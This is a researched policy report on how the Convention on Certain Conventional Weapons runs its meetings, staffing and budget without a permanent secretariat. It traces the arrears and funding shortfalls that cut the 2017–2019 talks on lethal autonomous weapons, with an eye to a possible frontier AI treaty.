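# How the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Runs Without a Standing Secretariat, and What That Implies for a Frontier AI Treaty

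## The Convention, its meetings and its lack of a secretariat, 1980 to 2008

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty of international humanitarian law, the body of rules that limits how armed forces may fight. It bans or restricts weapons that wound more cruelly than any military purpose requires, or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Mines, incendiary weapons and lasers built to blind are the best-known examples. States negotiated it under UN auspices in 1979 and 1980 and adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980. It took effect on 2 December 1983, according to a press release on the treaty's first review (United Nations, 1996). One of the treaty's few procedural clauses sets a ten-year period that starts on that date.

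A state that joins becomes a High Contracting Party, or party for short. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) recorded 123 parties, and the Wikipedia article *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* listed 128 in March 2026. The parties held informal talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in December 2016 they set up an expert group on the subject, which made the Convention the main UN forum for it.

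All this has happened without a standing secretariat, meaning a permanent staff that belongs to the treaty and has its own head, budget and legal mandate. The Convention is therefore an example of how little institutional support a treaty can operate with. The drafters of a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, would have to decide how much of that support to ask for.

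### A frame with protocols attached

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) puts its bans and restrictions in annexed protocols rather than in its eleven articles. There were three protocols at the start, and there are five today. A state must accept at least two when it joins and may add others later. Each protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that have consented.

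The Convention is thus a set of treaties with overlapping memberships. In November 2025, 107 states belonged to the amended protocol on mines, according to the United Nations' *Final document* (2025) of that protocol's yearly conference. The protocol on explosive remnants of war had 91 members in 2016. Although the Convention has no office, the members of each protocol hold their own conferences and share the costs.

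The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. This rule is not in the treaty. At the 2001 and 2006 review conferences, the president read out a statement, attached to Rule 34 of the rules of procedure, that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". The statement only describes the past and does not forbid voting, but in practice it has given every party a veto.

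### The tasks of a secretariat, and who has them here

Treaty secretariats usually organise meetings, keep records, handle parties' reports and advise the diplomats who chair the meetings. Some also use inspections, monitoring or data to verify that parties do what the treaty requires. The Convention and the two protocols with institutional clauses distribute these tasks as follows.

| Task | Convention (1980) | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Protocol V (2003) |
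|---|---|---|---|
| Organising meetings | The UN Secretary-General polls the parties and convenes a conference if enough agree | A conference every year, with no named organiser | A conference whenever a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, with no named organiser |
| Keeping records | The Secretary-General keeps the treaty and the list of who has joined; nobody has charge of meeting records | Nobody | Nobody |
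| Handling reports | No reports due | The Secretary-General circulates the parties' annual reports | The conference considers national reporting, with no named recipient |
| Advising chairs | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Verification | Nobody | Nobody; parties consult one another | Nobody; parties consult one another |

The only official with duties under the 1980 text is the UN Secretary-General, who acts as depositary, the keeper of the treaty's original and of the list of its members. These duties require no knowledge of weapons such as mines or lasers, and no meetings. Article 10 requires the depositary to tell all states about signatures, ratifications, consents to be bound by protocols, dates of entry into force and withdrawals. Under Article 7, if a state outside the treaty announces during a conflict that it accepts and applies the rules, the depositary must immediately inform the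 parties concerned. Article 11 requires the depositary to provide certified copies of the treaty in six languages.

The later protocols slightly expand the Secretary-General's role. Under Protocol V, a party can send a request for help with clearing unexploded munitions to the Secretary-General, who must pass it on and may assess the situation and recommend what help to give. The clause limits this work to "the resources available to the Secretary-General" and provides no additional money.

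Verification is the emptiest row in the table, and nobody carries out inspections. Article 14 of Amended Protocol II requires each party to prevent and punish violations by its own people, train its forces, and consult other parties, directly or through the Secretary-General, about problems of interpretation. Protocol V has a more limited version of the same clause. In 2006 the parties adopted what they called a compliance mechanism, and by 2016 they were asking the chair of their annual meeting to encourage more of them to submit compliance reports.

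A plausible reason for this, inferred from the text, is that most of the rules govern how soldiers use a weapon in war, and few limit what a state may own. An inspector visiting an arsenal in peacetime would find little to check. The drafters were extending the law of war, which has always relied on military discipline and national courts. A treaty of that sort can do without inspectors more easily than one that limits stockpiles or production.

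### Article 8: how to call a conference

The 1980 text provides for no regular meetings. It does contain a procedure for calling a conference, in Article 8, and the whole later calendar grew out of it. The ordinary route has four steps:

1. Any party may propose an amendment to the Convention or to a protocol that binds it, or propose a new protocol on another category of weapon. The proposal goes to the Secretary-General.
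2. The Secretary-General sends it to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference on it.
3. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen of them, the Secretary-General must promptly convene the conference.
4. The conference considers the proposal. Only parties may adopt an amendment to the Convention, and only the parties to a protocol may amend that protocol, with other states present as observers. For a new protocol, every state may attend and take full part.

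The minimum of eighteen was a very high requirement at first, because it was nine in ten of the twenty members needed for entry into force. It stopped mattering once membership reached 34, when a simple majority was also eighteen. With 128 parties, the number needed is 65.

The treaty lets a majority of the parties call a meeting over the objections of a minority, but under the parties' own practice, any one of the objecting states can then block a result. The Convention can therefore stall because too few states want to meet or because the states that meet can't agree. Lack of money, which Article 8 doesn't address, later became a third cause.

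Article 8 also lets any single party ask the Secretary-General to convene a conference if none has met by the ordinary route within ten years of the Convention's entry into force. The request needs no poll of the parties and no majority. Such a conference reviews the "scope and operation" of the Convention and its protocols, and may also consider amendments and new protocols. The text guarantees only one such review, but that conference may consider whether to provide for another at one party's request if a "similar period" passes without one.

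### From one review to a five-year habit

By 2 December 1993, ten years had passed without a review conference. Two weeks later the UN General Assembly welcomed France's request for one, and on 22 December a group of parties wrote to the Secretary-General to request one formally. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) records four sessions of government experts in Geneva between February 1994 and January 1995, three weeks of conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1995, and two resumed sessions in Geneva, one in January 1996 and one in April and May. At the first session in Vienna, 44 parties took part and 40 other states attended as observers.

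That conference took the first step towards a regular schedule. Its final declaration called for more frequent reviews and suggested considering one every five years. It set the next one for five years after its own amendments took effect, "but in any case not later than 2001". The 2001 limit decided the date, because the amended mines protocol took effect only in December 1998 and five years from then would have been late 2003.

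The conference described its decision as consistent with Article 8. That is a generous reading, because the clause it cited provides for a further conference after a period similar to the first, which was ten years. No party seems to have minded. When all the parties agree, they can evidently do much that the text does not provide for.

The second review conference met in Geneva from 11 to 21 December 2001, when the Convention had 88 parties. Maresca (2002) pointed out in *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that it was only the second since 1980. The conference used the same formula to set 2006 as the deadline for the next review, and the third conference met from 7 to 17 November 2006. The fourth followed in 2011, the fifth from 12 to 16 December 2016, the sixth from 13 to 17 December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026.

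The parties meet every five years to review the Convention, according to UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but no treaty clause sets that interval. The 2016 conference recalled only an agreement to hold reviews "on a regular basis". The reviews have also become shorter. The first took about six weeks of sessions, the second and third took eleven days each from opening to close, and the fifth and sixth took five days each.

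By 2005 the parties had also stopped calling review conferences by writing to the depositary under Article 8. According to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2006), the 2001 conference set the deadline for the third review, the General Assembly asked for a session in Geneva in November 2006, and the parties' annual meeting of November 2005 made the final decision on dates, preparation and costs. The annual meeting of 2015 did the same for the fifth review. This is convenient, but it means that calling a conference requires consensus at the annual meeting, whereas the Article 8 procedure requires only a majority. If the meeting failed to agree, a party would have to use the old procedure of proposing an amendment and winning the poll.

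### Meetings in between

The mines protocol, as amended in 1996, introduced the first yearly meeting. Article 13 requires the protocol's parties to hold a conference every year to review how the protocol is working, discuss matters arising from each other's reports, prepare for review conferences and consider technology that could protect civilians from mines. Each party must report annually on such things as mine clearance, legislation and the instruction of its armed forces, and the depositary must circulate the reports before the conference.

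Three of these conferences had met by December 2001, and the system is still in use. For the November 2025 conference, the United Nations listed reports from 68 of the 107 parties to the protocol and provided a table showing who had reported, when, and on which forms. The conference may discuss what the reports contain, but no staff are assigned to check whether they are true.

Article 10 of Protocol V, adopted in 2003, is looser and provides for a conference when a majority of the protocol's parties, and at least eighteen, agree to hold one. In practice these parties have also met every year, with the first conference in 2007 and the tenth by the end of 2016. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose expert meetings in the 1970s prepared the ground for the treaty, published the text of both protocols in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional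 Weapons* (2005).

In 2001 the Convention itself still had no meetings between reviews, and South Africa proposed a new article to create them, modelled closely on the clauses for mines. The Secretary-General would convene a conference of all parties within a year, and later conferences would follow whenever a majority of at least eighteen agreed. Parties would submit reports and share the costs. The draft assigned no staff to the conference.

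The parties did not adopt it. Instead, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), they committed themselves in their final declaration to "more frequent meetings of States Parties", scheduled a two-day meeting for December 2002 and set up a group of government experts to work in the meantime. Each annual meeting since then has rested on decisions of this kind, and no treaty clause obliges anyone to hold the next one.

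For a stranger to Geneva the resulting calendar is confusing, so it may help to separate the types of meeting:

- The review conference, about every five years, reviews the whole treaty and may adopt amendments and new protocols.
- The annual meeting of all parties sets mandates, dates and budgets between reviews.
- The annual conferences under Amended Protocol II and Protocol V involve only the parties to each protocol, with others as observers.
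- Groups of experts, open to all the parties concerned, do the detailed work and report to one of the bodies above.

The Convention's meeting schedule grew quickly. It had no conference in its first ten years, but the plan for 2002 included about 25 meeting days: 22 for the experts, two for the annual meeting and one for the mines protocol. The 2001 conference recommended holding the annual sessions back to back, which saves delegations some travel and concentrates most of the year's decisions in a few days of November or December.

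The new annual meeting soon did more than housekeeping. In November 2003 it adopted Protocol V, as UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains, on the understanding that states would still check the versions in languages other than English. The parties then approved corrections to the Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish texts, and the Secretary-General put them into effect as depositary. The binding texts added since 1980 are these:

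- 13 October 1995: Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons
- 3 May 1996: Amended Protocol II, on mines, booby-traps and other devices
- 21 December 2001: an amendment to Article 1, on the scope of the Convention
- 28 November 2003: Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war

Review conferences adopted the first three changes to the Convention, and an annual meeting adopted the fourth. All four came before the Convention had any staff of its own. This is some evidence that a treaty can develop without a secretariat, at least where the parties want the same thing and the UN helps.

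### Who pays under the treaty

Article 13 of Amended Protocol II and Article 10 of Protocol V contain nearly the same sentence on conference costs. The parties, and any other states that take part in a conference, pay for it according to the UN scale of assessments, "adjusted appropriately". The scale sets each member state's percentage of the UN's regular budget, mainly by the size of its economy.

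The adjustment is needed because not every UN member takes part. If the states sharing a bill account for 80 per cent of the UN scale, a state with a rate of 4 per cent pays 5 per cent of the bill, since 4 is one twentieth of 80. States outside the treaty that attend meetings pay at their unadjusted UN rate.

The 1980 Convention has no such clause. The same formula applies to its review conferences and annual meetings through the rules of procedure and what the United Nations called the practice of earlier disarmament conferences. The UN's regular budget does not cover these meetings, so the estimates for 2002 included a request that states pay as soon as they received their notices. Neither protocol provides for a due date, a penalty for late payment, or a reserve to cover the wait, so each meeting depends on when each state pays.

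### Borrowed staff

Before 2009, the UN's disarmament department, under its various names, booked the rooms, circulated the drafts and sat beside the chair. The UN Secretary-General nominated one of its officials as secretary-general of each review conference, and the parties confirmed the choice. The title lasted only as long as the conference. In 1995 the secretary-general of the conference was Sohrab Kheradi, deputy director of the UN Centre for Disarmament Affairs. When he could not attend the last session in 1996, his colleague Hannelore Hoppe stood in.

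In 2001 the post went to Vladimir Bogomolov and in 2006 to Peter Kolarov, both political affairs officers in the department's Geneva branch. Jerzy Zaleski, another officer from the branch, served as secretary of one of the main committees in 2001. In that year's conference papers, "the Secretariat" means the UN officials temporarily serving the conference, since the Convention had no secretariat of its own.

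The parties' chairs and coordinators were national diplomats who did much of the substantive work. Two coordinators, from the Netherlands and Bulgaria, led the expert work of 2002, and the Indian ambassador, who was to chair that year's annual meeting, was assigned to consult governments on compliance. A diplomat in such a role reports to a home government and usually moves on after a year or two, so continuity from one chair to the next depended on whichever UN officials remained.

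The cost estimate for the 2002 annual meeting shows how little staff support the Convention had. Of the US$343,000 total, about US$233,000 was for translating documents and producing records. About US$73,000 was for two temporary staff, one professional and one clerical, for nine months each. Another US$7,000 was for the office of the conference's secretary-general, nearly all of it an allowance on top of an existing UN salary. The US$868,100 estimate for the experts' three sessions had no line for staff.

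By 2002, the parties were therefore already paying for some staff time in instalments, through the budget of a two-day meeting. They had no unit of their own until 2009, when they created a small one inside UNODA.

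## A small support unit inside the United Nations and a growing debt, 2009 to 2016

By 2008 the Convention had more meetings than its borrowed staff could easily run. Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter many bomblets, took up five sessions that year on top of the regular conferences. That October the presiding officers of the annual meeting and the two protocol conferences proposed an Implementation Support Unit (the "support unit"). It would have three full-time professional staff and sit inside UNODA's Geneva branch.

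When the parties discussed the idea on 14 November 2008, most of the questions were about money. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2010), the Convention then had two political affairs officers. The parties paid for one, and the UN's regular budget paid for the other, Peter Kolarov, and for a documentation officer. Japan, Mexico and Colombia asked what the new unit would cost. The United States accepted the need for it but would not back it without figures.

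Kolarov put the cost of two professional posts at about US$400,000, when the Convention's total 2008 budget was about US$2 million. The director of the Geneva branch compared this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Its unit had three officers who cost US$500,000 a year, and the regular budget paid for their administrative support. The Dutch delegate complained that Japan stressed the Convention's importance but was non-committal about the money. The parties postponed the decision for a year.

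### The decision of November 2009

Ambassador Babacar Carlos Mbaye of Senegal, who chaired the 2009 meeting, brought the proposal back as a two-page draft decision, the United Nations' *Establishment of an implementation support unit* (2009). Mbaye argued that each of the five protocols had its own legal system and activities, and that the existing staff could hardly manage them all at once. He also argued that a permanent unit would preserve institutional memory.

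Most speakers at the opening session supported the unit, including the European Union, Brazil, China, Turkey, Morocco and Belarus, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010). Australia called the existing staff overstretched but wanted to discuss the unit's size and budget. Russia supported the unit on the condition that it bring no excessive bureaucracy and no rise in spending, though it would be hard to hire people without spending more. Mexico doubted the timing because of the global financial crisis, and preferred to wait for the 2011 review conference and a proper assessment of what the parties needed.

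Delegates raised harder questions in the afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2011). Norway saw no need for a new mechanism for the time being. It wanted the expert meetings on cluster munitions to stop because a separate treaty already dealt with those weapons, and it questioned the time and money spent on the talks. Japan's delegate said that existing mechanisms already performed the tasks in the draft, and asked for job descriptions to show why the work required three full-time staff. Canada had already given the fair answer that the budget for support had not kept pace with the number of protocols or the volume of work.

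UN Geneva (2009) reported that the meeting agreed on 13 November to create the unit. Any of the doubters could have blocked the decision under the consensus practice, but none did. At least two requests from the floor match the outcome. Australia had asked that the unit answer directly to the annual meeting, and the unit's head now reports there every year. India had asked for a statement that the growing workload "could benefit from a strengthened UNODA Geneva Branch", and the parties included it.

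India's courteous-sounding line reflected a serious proposal. In both years India argued that the Geneva branch deserved more money from the UN's regular budget. The parties could only note the idea, since the General Assembly controls that budget. They funded the unit through their own assessed contributions, the shares of the Convention's costs that each state must pay. The new unit's staff therefore depended on the parties paying their bills, unlike Kolarov, who was paid from the regular budget in 2008.

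### A mandate to assist

Switzerland had told the 2009 meeting that the Convention "needed its own secretariat". The unit the parties created is much less than that. Its mandate is in paragraphs 34 to 37 of the meeting's final report, and UNODA summarises the tasks along these lines:

- prepare documents and provide administrative support for the annual meeting and for the conferences under Amended Protocol II and Protocol V
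- help the parties communicate with one another and, on request, with international organisations
- receive and pass on information that the parties submit
- help parties put the Convention into practice, if they ask
- help to bring more states into the Convention
- carry out any other duty that the parties assign

The unit collects the parties' yearly reports and puts them online where a party allows it, but its mandate does not include verification, and still no one is responsible for checking the reports. In 2009, 28 of the 110 parties had submitted the agreed annual compliance report. The unit's mandate allows it to remind the others and offer to help them write one.

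It also has no authority to act on its own. None of the six tasks allows it to call a meeting, propose a rule or open an inquiry, and it advises an individual government only when that government asks. The annual meeting directs even the website and databases. The last task is open-ended, but only the parties can invoke it.

The unit has plenty to do within these limits. The calendar for 2010, its first full year, had seven meetings, which took up 20 days. The unit's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2023) describes the help it gave the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons. The staff advised on substance and procedure, analysed the parties' proposals and helped to draft the final report. They also compiled the definitions of autonomous weapons that parties had put forward over the years. Chairs presumably rely a good deal on such work, so the unit can have some influence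 on the talks, though only through the chair.

### Three UN offices behind one meeting

The annual meeting in November depends on three UN offices. Months in advance, the support unit consults the regional groups about who will chair it, briefs the nominees and prepares the papers. During the meeting, the unit advises the chair and helps write the final document.

UNODA employs the unit's staff. Its Geneva branch supervises personnel and spending under UN rules, and coordinates with the UN Office at Geneva, or UNOG, on conference services. UNOG supplies the room, the interpreters and the translators, and charges the parties for them. Its finance service sends the invoices, keeps the accounts and publishes monthly figures on who has paid.

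Staff from UNODA and the support unit shared the senior posts at the December 2016 review conference. Mary Soliman, acting director of UNODA's Geneva branch, was the conference's secretary-general. Bantan Nugroho, head of the support unit, and Hine-Wai Loose, a political affairs officer in the unit, were its secretaries.

The parties therefore buy services from the UN under the UN's rules. They decide how long to meet and which documents they want, but they have no treasury, and UNOG manages the account that holds their money. If the UN changes the terms on which it provides rooms or pays salaries, the unit can explain the change to the parties but cannot alter it.

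### What a meeting costs

The bill has two parts, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of that year's annual meeting. One covers the venue, documents and their translation, interpretation, any summary records, equipment, supplies and IT support. The other covers the secretariat's work, which in practice means the support unit.

For 2026, the United Nations' *Estimated Costs* (2025) put the five-day review conference at US$299,100 and the unit's staff at US$620,900, about two-thirds of the combined US$920,000. This total excludes the year's other meetings. In 2023, a year without a review conference, invoices to the parties totaled US$1,362,200.

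The conference estimate comes to about US$60,000 a day. The two-day annual meeting of 2002 was expected to cost about US$263,000, excluding staff, or more than twice as much per day even before adjusting for inflation. Paperwork probably explains much of the difference, because by 2016 the parties kept summary records only for the final sessions of their main meetings.

These proportions limit what the parties can save by meeting less, because the unit's staff are paid whether or not meetings take place. Dropping one day of the 2026 review conference would save at most about US$60,000, roughly what the unit's staff cost in five weeks.

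### Sharing the bill

The parties share the bill according to the adjusted UN scale. Before any minimum, the calculation is:

contribution = cost × (the state's UN rate ÷ the sum of the rates of all states sharing the cost)

In November 2017 the parties set out more detailed rules, including a minimum contribution of US$100. As an example, suppose that the two 2026 estimates, US$920,000 together, were the only costs of the year, and that the parties' UN rates added up to 90 per cent. Three invented parties would then pay as follows:

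| | UN rate | Share of the bill | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 9% | 10% | US$92,000 |
| Party B | 0.09% | 0.1% | US$920 |
| Party C | 0.001% | about 0.001% | US$100 |

Under the formula alone, Party C would owe about US$10. The minimum raises this to US$100 to help cover the cost of invoicing and collecting payment.

UNOG makes this first calculation as if no other states will attend, and later invoices any that do. Suppose non-parties with a combined UN rate of 2 per cent attend the review conference. The rates of the states sharing its US$299,100 cost then add up to 92 per cent, so the non-parties owe 2/92 of the cost, or about US$6,500. Party A's share of the conference falls from US$29,910 to about US$29,260, which gives it a credit of about US$650. UNOG has twelve months to close each year's account, so the credit from a 2026 conference would go towards the contribution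 for 2028.

The formula does not shift an unpaid share to the other parties. If Party A fails to pay its US$92,000, the account is short by a tenth, and Party B still owes US$920. This is fair to the states that pay, but it can leave the Convention with an approved budget and too little money to carry it out. A late payment by one large contributor can also do far more damage than late payments by dozens of small ones.

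### How the debt stayed out of sight

For years such shortfalls had little visible effect. Many treaty bodies ran up deficits but covered their running costs by moving money internally, according to the Arms Control Association's *As 2020 Dawns, Disarmament Treaties Face Financial Hardship*. Suppose a treaty's meetings cost US$300,000 a year and its parties pay US$270,000. If the UN can cover the missing US$30,000 from another account each year, the meetings still have interpreters and run their full length, but after five years the parties owe US$150,000.

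Diplomats had little reason to look into the debt. Before the end of 2016, financial issues were not a standing item on the agenda of the Convention's annual meeting. The support unit's yearly report already compared the estimated and actual costs of meetings, which would show whether a meeting had gone over budget but not which states had failed to pay for it.

In late 2015 the UN introduced Umoja, software that combines its accounts, purchasing and staff administration. The Arms Control Association explained that Umoja limited the UN's ability to move money across budget lines. The UN could no longer reliably cover a shortfall in one treaty's account with money from elsewhere. From 2016, the annual meetings of the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, lasted four days instead of five.

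The debt came from states' overdue contributions, or arrears, not from Umoja. But Umoja removed a form of credit that had kept meetings going while the arrears built up. The Convention now also had a liquidity problem, because it needed cash in its own account whenever it had to pay for a meeting or a salary.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Under the old practice, money that states had paid for one purpose could cover other states' debts for another, and the debtors felt no pressure to pay. But the Convention had no reserve to ease the transition, and its parties had about a year to start paying in advance for meetings that the UN had previously been willing to fund until they paid.

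### The warnings of December 2016 and Decision 6

At the Fifth Review Conference, the parties acknowledged that the money for any meeting now had to be available 90 days before it began. They attributed this to the UN's new accounting practices. In the final declaration, they promised to pay as soon as their invoices arrived and to deal with outstanding contributions in good time. The UN would try to streamline its invoicing.

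The 90-day rule fitted badly with the Convention's calendar, because the parties usually settle the next year's programme in November or December. They had planned the first session of the new expert group for 24 April 2017, which made 24 January the deadline. The review conference closed on 16 December, which left less than six weeks, including the year-end holidays, for UNOG to send invoices and governments to pay them.

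The parties seem to have recognized the difficulty. They made the April session conditional on meeting all financial requirements by 1 March, and reserved a week in August in case they missed that date. The expert meetings under the two protocols also had alternative dates in August, and the whole programme for 2017 was "subject to available resources".

Decision 6 was the conference's main attempt to get the finances under control. It had four parts:

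- Financial issues became a regular item on the agenda of the annual meeting.
- The 2017 meeting was to consider ways of saving money and working more efficiently.
- Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, who was to chair that meeting, would report on how the Convention could work within Umoja, after consulting the parties, the support unit and the UN's finance service.
- The support unit was to present a two-year budget to every annual meeting.

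The parties also asked the unit for regular updates on who had paid, and for a yearly financial report that would circulate as an official document. This added paperwork for a very small staff, but the change was overdue. A government is more likely to pay if every other delegation can see whether it has, and a two-year budget gives finance ministries earlier notice of what they will owe.

None of this brought in any money. The conference set no penalty for late payment, created no reserve, and in Decision 6 left the harder choices to the following year's meeting. It also approved ten days of expert talks on autonomous weapons for 2017 and a cost estimate for them. All the parties had agreed to the talks and knew their cost, but one of the two sessions was later cancelled because too few states had paid.

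## Cancelled talks and a suspended support unit, 2017 and 2018

The new expert group on autonomous weapons was due to meet for ten days in 2017, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India in the chair. The first session was planned for April, or for August if the parties paid late, and the second for 13 to 17 November.

The April dates lapsed, which left 21 to 25 August. Under the UN's 90-day rule, the funds for that week had to be in the account by 23 May. Ambassador Matthew Rowland, the chair-designate of the annual meeting, warned the parties several times that they would probably lose meetings if they did not pay. On 30 May he announced that the August session was cancelled for lack of money, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017). The Campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning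 such weapons.

The group therefore first met on 13 November, eleven months after the parties had created it. Although the group was a formal body, it had only five days that year, no more than the informal talks had in 2015 or 2016. Delegations spent much of the week on preliminaries. On Wednesday they were still making general statements left over from Monday, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. Most states thought a good next step would be to at least outline a working definition of an autonomous weapon.

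The annual meeting opened on 22 November, two working days after the group finished, so governments had very little time to study the group's report before deciding on its next steps. They gave the group another ten days of meetings for 2018.

### Who owed the money

Several states were behind on their payments. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, citing the UN's official summary, reported that Brazil accounted for 86 per cent of the outstanding contributions to four disarmament treaties, including the Convention. Brazil's share of the Convention's own arrears may have been higher or lower. It had last paid the Convention in 2010.

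The sums were small for a country of Brazil's size. Its rate on the UN scale for 2016 to 2018 was 3.823 per cent. If the parties' rates added up to about 90 per cent, Brazil's share of the Convention's costs was about 4.2 per cent, or about US$60,000 of a yearly bill of US$1.4 million. That is roughly the cost of one conference day in the UN's estimates for 2026.

Seven unpaid years at that level would come to about US$420,000, though the real debt was probably somewhat smaller because Brazil's rate had been lower in the earlier years. A five-day session at 2026 prices would cost about US$300,000. These rough figures suggest that Brazil's accumulated debt was about as large as the cost of the cancelled week, but that its 2017 contribution alone would not have prevented the cancellation.

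Brazil was probably not the only cause of the May 2017 shortfall. An account can also run short in May because states that do pay are waiting for their own budgets to pass. It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from these late payers and how much from long-term debtors. The new rule treated a government three months late the same as one seven years late.

Brazil's reasons are also unclear. It spoke on finances at the annual meeting that November, but the United Nations recorded only the names of the speakers on that item. Brazil had stopped paying long before its deep recession of 2015 and 2016, so the recession can't explain why it stopped. The bill may have been small enough for a large government to overlook.

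There is also no sign that Brazil had cleared its treaty debts by the end of 2018. That December, a joint statement by non-governmental organisations named Brazil, Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina as the main debtors to the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018).

### The support unit stops work

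For 2018 the parties again made the dates of the talks depend on funding. The expert group could meet in April if the funds arrived by 1 February, and would otherwise start in August. The parties also adopted new payment rules. This time enough money arrived, and the group met from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August.

All seven of the Convention's meetings in 2018 went ahead, according to Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But they described the Convention's "continuing fiscal instability" as a main theme of the discussions.

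According to the Arms Control Association, the support unit temporarily stopped work in 2018 because there was no money to pay its staff, and the parties considered dismantling it completely. The association's account, written around the end of 2019, does not give exact dates for the suspension or name the parties that favoured abolition.

UN records use milder language, but they fit this account:

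- In November 2017 the parties asked the incoming chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, to look for further measures to make the secretariat's support more stable.
- In November 2018 they asked UNODA to lend the unit temporary staff for 2019, if there was enough money, and "without prejudice to future staffing arrangements".
- In November 2019 they declared the unit "the essential element" for carrying out the Convention and keeping it running, and some of them wanted its staff contracts to have first call on the money.

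The 2018 request is the most informative, because a fully staffed unit would hardly have needed to borrow people. Its closing phrase also left the unit's future open, as one would expect if some parties wanted to close it. Delegations had discussed the unit separately from the general finances at that meeting. Only Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland spoke after the chair's presentation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018).

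UNODA's Geneva branch probably prepared the year's seven meetings. It had done this work until 2009, it employed the unit's staff, and the parties turned to it for 2019. The names in the final reports also suggest this. In November 2017 the secretary of the annual meeting was Bantan Nugroho, the head of the unit, with a colleague from the unit assisting. Two years later the secretary was Heegyun Jung, whom the United Nations listed only as a political affairs officer. The branch's director, Anja Kaspersen, was secretary-general of both meetings.

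If so, the Convention was for a time relying on borrowed staff again, as it had in its first decades. Diplomats at the meetings may have noticed little difference. The unit's less visible duties, such as chasing reports, answering parties' questions and encouraging new states to join, were easier to put off. No state joined the Convention in 2018, although one year's figure is weak evidence.

In 2018 the parties paid for all ten days of talks but for a while could not pay the staff who prepared them. Timing may be part of the reason. A meeting needs one sum by a known date, whereas salaries need cash every month, including the early months when many governments have not yet paid their contributions. In 2017 the parties had kept their staff but lost a week of talks, so they apparently did not have the cash for both.

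Kārkliņš proposed a contingency fund or a voluntary reserve to cover such gaps. Boulanin and colleagues reported that the parties rejected both ideas in November 2018. Australia argued in its Geneva mission's *CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties* (2018) that no cash-flow measure would solve non-payment, and doubted that states already failing to pay their compulsory share would contribute to a voluntary fund. It accepted that a reserve would bring temporary relief, and welcomed the chair's assurance that the money would not cover other states' arrears.

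Canada took a similar view in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn. According to the United Nations, it was "troubled by the precarious state" of the Convention and open to various remedies, but thought the treaty's financial health ultimately depended on every party paying its contributions and arrears. Both countries were right about the cause, but the support unit's staff still needed their salaries while those contributions went unpaid.

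### Seven days for 2019

The same November meeting had to decide how long the expert group should meet in 2019. The group had recommended ten days, but some states wanted 20 to make faster progress. In a statement to the meeting published by Human Rights Watch, campaigners asked for at least four weeks and a new protocol by 2020, and noted that most states strongly preferred ten days.

UN officials had meanwhile costed a much shorter programme. UNODA listed among the meeting's documents a budget for 2019 and 2020 "with LAWS 5 days" (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). The label suggests that there were versions for other lengths. It is unclear from the label whether officials chose five days because of the state of the account or because they expected some parties to insist on a shorter programme.

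The parties settled on seven days of talks, five in March and two in August. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), none of the 88 states at the meeting had opposed continuing the talks, but Russia alone brought the number of days down from ten. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN's work, gave the same account and added that an overwhelming majority had wanted ten days.

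Both organisations supported the campaign for a ban and had reason to be angry with Russia. But Boulanin and colleagues, who had no such stake, also attributed the cut to Russia's insistence. The argument lasted until 11:55 on the Friday night. Russia spoke 14 times during the debate on the final report, more than any other delegation, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers.

Russia openly opposed creating the expert group in 2016, though it did not block consensus. At the group's first session in November 2017, it expressed concern about the pace and asked for "little steps". The cut to seven days was consistent with that position.

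Some states in the dispute cited the cost to delegations of taking part, which is a real burden for a small foreign ministry that has to send its experts to Geneva. That cost falls on each government's travel budget and is unrelated to the Convention's arrears. Three fewer days would save the Convention itself about US$180,000 at 2026 prices, a useful sum in a year when the parties were also asking UNODA to lend them staff.

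Even so, the outcome looks more like a compromise than a budget decision. If money had decided the matter, the parties could have taken the five-day plan that officials had already costed. They settled on seven days, which falls between that plan and what most parties wanted. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020), the 2019 programme also included several days of informal consultations, which presumably made up for some of the lost time at lower cost.

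Russia also blocked proposals that week to keep incendiary weapons as a separate item on the next year's agenda, with some support from China and Cuba. Money had even less to do with this, because an agenda item costs almost nothing.

### Lack of money or lack of hurry

The expert group may have lost time because the Convention ran out of money. Alternatively, the shortage may have given states that were in no hurry to discuss limits on autonomous weapons a convenient excuse for delay.

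For 2017, the first reading fits the evidence better. Rowland gave lack of funds as the reason for the cancellation, which came a week after the 90-day deadline. When enough money arrived the next year, the group met for all ten of its days.

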